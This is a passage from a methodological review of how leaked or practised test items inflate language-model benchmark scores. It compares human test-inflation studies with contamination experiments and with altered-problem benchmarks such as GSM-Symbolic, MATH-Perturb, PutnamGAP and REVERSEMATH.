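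The parallel form was a new set of items built to the same plan as Test B, and the pupils did almost exactly as well on it. Koretz and colleagues included it mainly to check whether pupils would try less hard on a test that did not count, and apparently they did not. The result is also the most useful one here for questions about AI benchmarks, because scores did not drop on new items but dropped a lot on a different test of the same subject. This suggests that the pupils had probably learned how to do the kind of question in Test B rather than memorised its items.

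The paper acknowledges that recent practice complicates this result, since the pupils took the parallel form a few weeks after the real test. A typical retest gain on an alternate form, about 0.22 standard deviations, would have moved them from the 78th percentile to about the 84th, but they stayed at the 78th. Unfamiliar items or low effort could have offset a gain from practice. But pupils whose schools had prepared them for Test B all year may have had little to gain from another sitting. The group was also small, with 136 pupils in mathematics.

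The result was weaker in reading. The same pupils scored at the same grade equivalent on Test B and Test C, and their percentile ranks differed by only four points. But reading scores on Test B had risen by just one month between 1987 and 1990, so there was hardly any gain to inflate. Schools also varied widely. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower.

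The study did not assign schools to prepare or not to prepare for a test, so other changes could have contributed to the decline on Test C between 1986 and 1990. Koretz and colleagues checked the most obvious one, a change in the share of minority pupils. Scores fell somewhat more in schools where that share had grown, but on average it had barely changed. They inferred from the scores that teachers were focusing on content specific to the test, but the paper contains no observations of lessons. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this line of research, objects that the district and both tests are unidentified. The researchers had to agree to anonymity to get access, and even so another district withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences. But the objection has some force, because a gap between two tests depends partly on how much their content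 overlaps, and outsiders cannot check this for Test B and Test C.

### New items of the same type

These studies lead to the prediction that any test-taker, human or not, who is given new items of the same type can no longer recall the answers but can still recall the method.

Suppose a candidate scores 80 out of 100. Without preparation, the candidate would have scored 50. Rehearsed methods added 20 marks, and remembered answers added 10. The candidate should score about 70 on a fresh paper with the same types of question, and about 50 on an equally difficult paper with unfamiliar types. An examiner who sets only the first of these papers will detect the effect of remembered answers but not the effect of rehearsed methods. If the candidate had remembered no answers, as was probably the case for most of the pupils who took Test B, the score would not drop at all on that paper, and the examiner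 might wrongly conclude that preparation had made no difference.

The prediction is about the direction of the changes, and their sizes could be very different for AI models, partly because of memory. A person who takes a test once will remember only some of the items, and retest gains shrink over time, although estimates of how long they take to disappear range from two to thirteen years. A model can store far more text and retains it as long as its parameters stay the same, so answer recall could matter more for models than it seems to in the retest studies.

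Models also get far more practice than students. The students with the most mathematics in their PISA booklets answered about 25 more questions than those with the least, and never saw a solution. A model can train on thousands of questions of one type with worked answers. People's gains seem to level off by the third test, but that is no reason to expect a model's gains to level off after three examples or even thousands.

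The last difference makes models easier to study. Psychologists cannot undo a student's exposure to a test, so they need alternate forms or separate groups of people, and they can never be sure that the forms are equally hard or the groups equally able. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can save a copy, train it on a set of test items, and compare it with the unchanged original on any test they like. Neither version learns from being tested unless someone trains it on the results. If the trained copy does better, the researchers know exactly what extra practice it had.

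## Experiments that train models on test problems

Comparing released models is a poor way to learn how leaked test items affect scores. A model that was trained on a benchmark's test items may also be larger or newer than one that was not, and either difference could explain a higher score. Some researchers therefore add test items to the training data and keep everything else the same.

Training a model from scratch lets researchers control all of its training data, but it is so expensive that the models have to be very small. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, works with larger models, but their original training data may already include the test.

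### Copies of a test in a model's first training

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of models from scratch. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, while widely used models have billions. The researchers mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, into ordinary web text. The copies replaced some of the web text, so that all models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens.

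One copy of MATH is about 1.4 million tokens. The largest models trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so a hundred copies made up 2% of their training data, compared with a fifth for the smallest models.

Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the problems solved hardly any more of them than models trained on none. At around a hundred copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, and separately changed the numbers without changing the wording. No model scored above 0.04% on these versions, or two problems in 5,000, even after training on 316 copies of the originals. The models were recalling answers and little else, since rewording alone was enough to make them fail. But models this small can do almost no competition mathematics, and a larger model might well learn some methods from the same copies.

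A single copy did not noticeably raise the number of correct answers, but it did change the models. The researchers also measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the correct solution. They fitted a curve to the losses of models of different sizes:

loss = E + K × C^(−a),

where C is the amount of computation used in training and E, K and a are fitted constants. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so E is the loss that no model trained on this text could beat, however large. Without any copies E was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.7% for each correct token. Almost all the models that had read one copy had a lower loss than that. With 316 copies E was 0.0347, or about 96.6% per token.

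Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, on the usual assumptions about scaling curves, training on one copy of the test problems can improve a model more than infinite computation on clean text. This probably shouldn't be taken literally, because they extrapolated to infinity from five small models, and their clean text was general web pages. They have firmer evidence that one copy changes a model's probabilities well before the model gets more answers right.

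### Why long solutions are harder to memorise

The delay makes sense because a model has to write out a whole solution to score on MATH. The solutions run from 15 tokens to nearly 2,000, and a model reciting one can go wrong at any token. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, its chance of reciting 100 tokens without an error is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 400 tokens, the chance is under 2%.

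Most of the models did somewhat better than this, because they gave the correct next token a higher probability as they got further into a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the token at position t was roughly B + A × t^(−α). The sum of these losses over the whole solution determines the chance of reciting it.

If B is clearly above zero, the chance shrinks by a constant factor with each token, as in the example above, and becomes negligible for long solutions. If B is close to zero and α is below 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. With A = 0.05 and α = 0.5, it is 39% for 100 tokens, 15% for 400 and 1.4% for 1,900. If α is above 1, the later losses are so small that their sum stays finite. With A = 0.5 and α = 2, the chance never falls below 44%, however long the solution. The researchers call this "lock-in", and it happens only with heavy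 contamination.

Recitation also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so it always produces a memorised token that has a probability of 0.6. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it misses that token four times in ten. Scores changed little up to a temperature of about 0.56, then fell quickly. Going from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40 for models with 1,000 copies, to the level of models with no copies, and by a factor of about two for models with ten copies or fewer. The loss was greater on longer solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature to 1 removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400.

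Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. It would be a convenient test for recitation, but none of their models could solve MATH problems by reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much high temperature would lower the score of a model that can. The drop should be smaller, since there are many ways to write a correct solution and one unexpected word need not make it wrong.

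### Later training can wash the copies out

The same researchers trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, adding only new text. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for models trained without copies of the test problems. For models trained with enough copies, it raised the loss, because the copies were now a smaller share of the training data. The extra text began to raise the loss at about 32 copies in models with 34 million parameters, and at about one copy in models with 93 million.

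Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found the same fading in models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. They compared the amount of training text with the Chinchilla amount, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Models could forget items they had seen 144 times once the training text exceeded five times the Chinchilla amount. Many current models train on far more than that. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens gets about 42 times the Chinchilla amount.

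*The Contamination Paradox* (2025) examines why leaked items have a large effect in some experiments and little in others. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that memorisation depends on the share of the training text that the items take up. If so, a few copies among trillions of tokens of web text may matter very little. Timing probably matters too. The exact copies of ZebraLogic items in Olmo 3's data were in the last stage of its training, so no new text came after them to weaken their effect.

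When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, the loss on the test fell for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and rose for models trained on more. Yet on test problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions. For the models whose test loss rose, a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that fine-tuning had done harm.

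### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues used larger models and added the test items by fine-tuning. They had earlier searched Olmo 3's training data with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then picked out the training texts whose numbers were closest to those of each test item and had a language model judge them.

Their figure of 76% for CodeForces needs some caution. An item counts if the judge accepts any one of its 100 closest texts, so even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the figure. If the judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of texts, about 76% of items would have at least one false duplicate. The hand-labelled sample is too small to rule this out, although a second model rechecked the accepted pairs and must have removed some errors. The judge also missed real duplicates, which lowers the figure. The results for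 the single closest text are more reliable. That text was a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces items and 90% of MBPP items.

The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of each of three benchmarks, using either exact copies or semantic duplicates that they had generated, with worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The results, in per cent correct, include a few that appeared earlier:

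| Benchmark (related benchmark) | Training examples | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
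| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Duplicates, reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Duplicates, reordered, renamed and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects. A language model writes each story as a long narrative based on a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. The researchers made duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing the facts about the innocent suspect. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on copies or duplicates. This is probably because all 250 mysteries can be solved by the same method, going through the same list of facts for each suspect. Some of the gain may also come from imitating the stronger model's reasoning, since solutions from a better teacher raised scores further.

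Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its training data that were closest to MuSR items without being duplicates. These texts covered similar subjects, but accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%.

On MBPP, training on exact copies of half the problems mostly raised scores on that half, while training on semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves and on HumanEval. The semantic duplicates were more varied, since the researchers had asked for several solutions to each task, with different approaches and a comment above each line. Training on them may have taught the model something about programming in general. However, the benchmarks are small. The standard errors on MBPP are about 3.4 points, so the 7-point rise on the half that was not duplicated could be partly chance, and the rise on HumanEval is only about twice its standard error.

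ZebraLogic is the other exception. It consists of logic puzzles about working out, for example, who lives in which house and drinks what. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on both halves, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles and solutions were too different from the originals. The other half was also not really new to the model, because about half of all ZebraLogic items were already in its training data. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage of its fine-tuning, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. The researchers found the copies only in the third stage's data, so most of the improvement came before the model was trained on them.

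Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change, which the researchers take as a sign that the gains were shallow. This evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, the set of detective puzzles, and ARC-Challenge tests school science, which has little to do with logic puzzles. Only the score on HumanEval, the best match of the three related benchmarks, changed.

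### A smaller dose

Training only on test items is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a mixture. They estimated that each MBPP item has about four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of MuSR items, using four duplicates for each of 125 items. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on this mixture, and trained the same models on the ordinary examples alone for comparison.

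After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher on the 125 items and 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125. Both Qwen models gained steadily. The result for Olmo 3 is less certain, because halfway through training it scored no differently from the comparison model on the other 125 items, and more than half of the final 11-point gap came from a fall in the comparison model's score. Exact copies gave Olmo 3 no advantage on those items but helped the Qwen models about as much as the duplicates did.

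The researchers describe this dose as realistic, but it may be too high for most benchmarks. At 4 in 10,000 training examples per test item, duplicates of MBPP's 257 test tasks would make up about a tenth of all training examples, unless many examples duplicate several tasks at once. MBPP also consists of very common programming tasks, while the same search found no duplicates of MuSR. But developers now often generate reworded training examples on purpose, so commercial models may be trained on more duplicates than Olmo 3 was.

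All these runs also used fine-tuning instead of full training, and the half-benchmark experiments adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Test items that appear early in full training, among trillions of other tokens, may have less effect.

The MuSR result matters most for people who keep some items secret. If an examiner published 125 mysteries, kept another 125 secret, and tested a model trained on the published ones, the model would score 87.9% on the published items and 87.3% on the secret ones. The examiner would wrongly conclude from these similar scores that the model had not benefited from the published items, when without them it would have scored about 66% on both sets. The same check would have worked with exact copies of MBPP, where the scores were 63.0% on the published items and 48.8% on the secret ones. Like the parallel form of Test B, a held-out set of a known type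 can reveal answer recall but not method recall.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If new items cannot reveal this kind of practice, evaluators could instead make sure that every model has had it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of the test, such as practice questions in its format, even if it includes no test items. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

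They tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, and modelled accuracy as

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead when training computation is equal. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This made the lead small and statistically insignificant, mainly because the older models improved so much. The researchers also produced a similar lead by fine-tuning only some of the older models.

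Newer models probably lead on multiple-choice tests because they have become better at answering with a letter. Memorised items do not seem to explain the lead. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by comparing how probable a model finds each full answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no lead under this scoring, but a large one appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the same questions, listed the answers as A, B, C and D, and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each full answer, the newer models' lead there disappeared.

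The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The older models may have caught up because training on 600,000 mathematics problems taught them mathematics. If so, the newer models' original lead was a real difference in ability, even if it came from practice. Testing models after equal preparation measures how good they are after that training rather than how good they are today.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranks 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's own training set. Before fine-tuning, two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time (a Kendall's τ, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.52). Afterwards they agreed about 88% of the time (τ of 0.76). For mathematics τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, but this comes from a single pair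 of benchmarks. The paper says that testing models after equal preparation measures their potential, and that people who want to use a model as it is should still test it without fine-tuning.

Better agreement does not prove that the new rankings are right. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings that mostly reflect size would also agree with each other. But Zhang and colleagues find that scores after fine-tuning correlate with the computation used in training. They also show that a base model's skill at predicting ordinary text before any fine-tuning predicts its later ranking well, so fine-tuning probably did not create the agreement.

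Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute data affects a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which practice data they used. Their alternative uses one question with a known answer to teach the model the format. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers. It attempts each question many times, and the training rewards the most common answer. For example, if 20 of 32 attempts at a question give the answer 12, the model learns to answer 12.

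They applied this to a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions of it that other teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. In those teams' published scores, these versions led the original by an average of 27 points. When all the models were equally prepared, the lead almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the solutions of a much stronger model and stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel also found that models can score below their ability because a test is unfamiliar. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, models that started with low scores became about as accurate as doctors.

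None of these methods stops a model from recalling test answers it has already memorised, and rewarding its most frequent answer could even strengthen that recall. But giving every model the same preparation might reduce developers' incentive to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current ones have no Nash equilibrium, meaning a state in which no developer could gain by changing its own training. With equal preparation, and under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality. However, equal preparation requires evaluators to fine-tune every model they compare, and some commercial developers do not easily allow this.

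## Tests that alter known problems

Researchers who cannot fine-tune a model can still change the questions they give it. If a model solves a problem by reasoning, a harmless change to the problem should not affect its score, and the model should stop using the usual method when a change makes that method fail. A model that relies on recall should do worse after at least one of these changes.

### Three alterations to one problem

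*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a question about the price of a phone call. Each minute costs $0.60, but after 10 minutes the price drops to $0.50 a minute. How much does a 60-minute call cost? The standard method is to price the first 10 minutes and the remaining 50 separately and add them, which gives $6 + $25 = $31.

An examiner could start by rewording the question. For example, the new version could say that a hotel charges guests 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes of a call and 50 cents a minute after that, then ask for the price of an hour-long call. The answer is still $31. Rewording detects memorisation only in a model that needs the exact words to recall the answer, like the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on hundreds of copies of MATH. A model that recognises the reworded question can still recall "$31".

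Changing the numbers also detects a model that has only memorized the answer "$31". If the prices are $0.70 and $0.40 and the call lasts 45 minutes, the correct answer is $7 + $14 = $21. Like other new problems of a known type, this version detects whether a model is recalling the answer, but not whether it is recalling the method.

To detect method recall, the examiner has to change the problem so that the known method gives a wrong answer. Suppose the phone company adds that if a call lasts longer than ten minutes, the lower price applies to the whole call. With the new numbers, the call costs 45 × $0.40 = $18. A model that recalls the old method and splits the call will still answer $21.

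| Version | Correct answer | Remembered answer | Answer by the rehearsed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $31 | $31 | $31 |
| New wording | $31 | $31 | $31 |
| New numbers | $21 | $31 | $21 |
| New numbers and new condition | $18 | $31 | $21 |

The last version changes the numbers as well as the condition because otherwise both kinds of recall would lead to the same wrong answer, $31. Even so, an answer of $21 does not prove that a model recalled the method, because someone who has never seen such a question but skims over the last sentence will also say $21. A model that answers $18 may simply have practised both kinds of tariff.

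### GSM-Symbolic and what newer models do on it

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 variants. Most scored lower than on the originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers mentioned contamination as one possible explanation, and hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

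Many of these drops could be noise. There were only 100 original questions, and a model that gets 87 right might easily have got 83 or 91 on another hundred of the same kind. In their statistical test, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the originals as exact. They acknowledge in an appendix that their results are not significant under the assumptions that Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov prefer in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*.

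Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original study's models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, using a method that accounts for how hard each template is. Only eight had a statistically significant drop. They also found that the variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight. For two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except learned patterns.

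GSM-Symbolic became better known for another alteration, which adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but the model o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On questions with such clauses, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%.

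*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added clauses had not been released, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Accuracy again dropped a lot. But many of the clauses were ambiguous, such as one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of 945 clauses to be irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

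The newer models mostly ignore clauses that are clearly irrelevant, and on this evidence GPT-4o did too. The filter may have made the test too easy, though. If GPT-5.5 makes the same mistakes as the models in the test, it will have removed the clauses that mislead them. A second model, auditing the same clauses, kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and accuracy still did not fall detectably. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes the benchmark as a test of elementary arithmetic that current models have saturated, so we can no longer learn much about them from it either way.

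### Changes that defeat the usual method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, separated changes that leave the method intact from changes that defeat it. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two variants of each. The simple variant needs the same method as the original, while the hard variant looks almost the same but needs a different one. All the answers changed. The researchers tested 18 models without tools, and these are some of the results, in per cent correct:

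| Model | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The best models did about as well on the simple variants as on the originals, so recalling answers cannot have contributed much to their scores. By contrast, MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the originals that came from MATH's published training set, but only 7.3% of their simple variants. The rest of the 279 originals came from MATH's test set, and it solved 5.2% of those and 7.8% of their variants. It had apparently memorized solutions to the training problems without learning methods it could use on new numbers.

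All 18 models did worse on the hard variants, by between 5 and 32 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that models memorise techniques and apply them without checking whether they still fit. In one of their examples, ten people sit at a round table and someone chooses three of them at random. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, the three have a speaking order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker is in the middle in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of those failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

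Such errors look like recall, but they may explain only part of the drop. The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorisation and the rest to ordinary failures such as miscalculations and missed cases. With a sample this small, the true share due to memorisation could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

Huang and colleagues say that the hard variants need more advanced skills than the original problems, and some of their changes raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number too large for trial and error. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard changes make the problems somewhat more complex. To separate difficulty from recall, researchers could give both versions to good students who had seen neither. If the students also lost 16 points, difficulty alone could account for o1-mini's drop.

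*MATH-Perturb* avoids this difficulty in a further experiment, which compares a model's answers to the same hard variants with and without a worked example. The example was the original problem and its solution, placed before each hard variant, so the model had just seen the old method. This corrected many wrong answers but also turned many right answers into wrong ones, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. A recent example of a method seems to mislead a model in some cases and help it in others. However, Claude got the round-table problem right only half the time without any example, so some answers would have changed if the models had simply been asked again.

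### Putnam problems with new symbols and constants

The William Lowell Putnam Competition is an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. Its problems are much harder than GSM8K's, and many books contain their solutions. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, took 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and made five variants of each. The originals and variants together form PutnamGAP, a benchmark of 6,306 items.

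Four of the variants only rename the variables, so x might become "populationDensity", "walnutVioletTerrace", the misleading "primeFieldOrder" or the random string "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v". The fifth variant changes the constants in the problem but keeps the steps of the solution.

The researchers tested 18 models. OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5% of the originals. It did slightly better with descriptive names, but lost 4.7 points with random strings and 12.9 points with new constants. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 18, solved about 78% of the originals and lost 5.4 and 14.9 points. Claude Opus 4 fell from 26.5% to 13.8% with new constants, which is nearly half of its score. Hao and colleagues say that the results are consistent with the possibility that some of the models' success comes from memorising leaked problems. (The paper is not entirely consistent about the numbers. Its discussion gives o3's scores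 as 48.8% and 38.5%.)

Renaming variables can lower scores slightly. A person would also make more mistakes in a long proof where every x is a string of 12 random characters. Ordinary rewording has a similarly modest effect. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) varies only the wording of problems. With the reworded problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score went from 96.1% to 96.4%, Claude Opus's from 75.4% to 72.1%, and Qwen3-32B's from 89.2% to 84.8%.

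The drop with new constants is too large to be noise, because each model answered over a thousand pairs of problems. It is also unlikely to come from models recalling the method, since the old method still works. One explanation is that models partly remember the published solutions. About three-quarters of the problems ask for a proof, where remembering the whole argument would help a lot. Another explanation is that the new problems are harder, because people who write competition problems pick constants that make the algebra work out neatly, while Hao and colleagues' program picked new ones at random from a permitted range.

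Some of the new problems could also be wrong. The model o3 wrote them, and five copies of o3 checked them repeatedly. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed problem had less than a one in ten billion chance of getting through. This assumes that the five copies make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. It also assumes that each copy accepts a flawed problem 4% of the time, but that figure comes from checking 25 problems the copies had rejected, which is little evidence of how often they wrongly accept one. Human checkers reviewed a tenth of the items and found no substantive errors, which is better evidence. If they missed nothing, faulty problems are probably too rare to explain a drop of 13 or 15 points.

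### Swapping what is given and what is asked

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses a problem by giving the model the old answer and asking for one of the old numbers. In the reversed phone problem, a 60-minute call costs $31, each minute after the first ten costs $0.50, and the model must find the price of each of the first ten minutes. The last 50 minutes cost $25, which leaves $6 for the first ten, or $0.60 each. A model can't solve this by recalling the old answer, $31, because that number is now part of the question.

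The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite problems from six benchmarks and to check that each new problem had a single answer. This gave 1,528 reversed problems. They tested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ten times on each problem.

Reversing the problems lowered some scores and raised others. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 52.1% to 41.4%, but Gemma 3 27B rose slightly from 95.0% to 96.1%. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME problems, while Gemma 3 27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on the 2025 ones. Each AIME year had only 28 reversed problems, so these scores are rough. Reversal can also make a problem easier, because an AIME answer can be any whole number up to 999, while the numbers in the original questions, which the reversed problems ask for, are often small and easier to guess.

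An average score can stay the same while results on many individual problems change. On MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, models often solved a problem but failed its reversed version, or the other way around. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that shared training data may be one reason, although models from one family also share much else.

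Zhao and colleagues also counted how often a model answered a reversed problem with the original answer. This happened in 2.9% of cases on MATH-500, which dates from 2021, and in 0.4% on the 2025 AIME problems. They think models may have memorised more of the older problems. But a reversed problem contains the original answer, so a model can copy it without having memorised anything. On GSM8K, the rate was 5.7% when the researchers added the reversed question but left the original question in place, probably because some models answered the original. When they rewrote the problems properly, it was 1.4%. The researchers call their evidence on memorisation "suggestive rather than conclusive" and attribute the failures on AIME problems mainly to difficulty.

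### How consistent current models are

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a benchmark of easy questions that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The benchmark has 544 questions in families of four closely related variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

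The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they got every variant right in an average of 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Independent errors would explain much of this gap, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four variants right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. All five models succeeded at least once in every family, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual tasks, where extra reasoning time helped much less than on text.

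These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

Humanity's First Exam measures reliability, not contamination. Kelly and colleagues wrote new starting questions, so there was no well-known original for a model to have memorized. A model that gets three variants right and the fourth wrong is inconsistent, and this can happen without memorization.

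The result affects how to read the other tests. If good models sometimes miss one of four new, easy variants, they will also sometimes solve a famous problem and miss its variant by chance. A single failure of this kind is therefore weak evidence of recall. To establish recall, researchers need to show that models fail clearly more often on the variants than on the originals, and that the variants are no harder.

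### When the variants become familiar

Altered problems also stay new only for a while. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the resulting variants, so developers can train on both.

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested how much such practice helps. Their program generates new problems from 44 types of task, such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They estimate that even a training set of a trillion examples would have less than a 0.1% chance of containing a given problem. They trained five models on 66,000 generated problems and tested them on others. Scores rose by 27% to 38% on the easy and medium tasks, and by 10% to 15% on the hard ones.

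The trained models could not have remembered the answers, so they must have got better at these types of task, and they may also have learned something more general about algorithms. Their gains on the easier tasks are large, which fits the earlier result that training on semantic duplicates of some MuSR mysteries raised scores on the others. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless present the smaller gain on the hard tasks as a sign that the benchmark resists contamination.

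Developers also have a good reason to train on altered problems, because doing so can improve their models. Zhao and colleagues recommend their reversed problems as training data. They trained four small models on 1,000 GSM8K problems plus the reverse of each, and for comparison trained the same models on two copies of each original. The models trained with reversed problems scored higher in 17 of 24 comparisons across six benchmarks. If developers follow this advice, future models will have practised working backwards from an answer, and reversing a problem will no longer prevent them from using their usual method.

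## Comparing scores on published and new problems

A model may recognise an altered problem because it is still close to the original. To avoid this, researchers can write entirely new problems of the same kind. They then test the model on the published problems, which it may have seen in training, and on the new ones, which it cannot have seen. The gap between the two scores estimates how much of the published score comes from earlier exposure. This estimate includes answer recall but leaves out most method recall, because remembered methods also help with new problems of the same kind.

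The estimate is right only if the two sets are equally hard. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap into three parts, which in terms of accuracy are

old score − new score = inflation + extra difficulty of the new set + sampling error.

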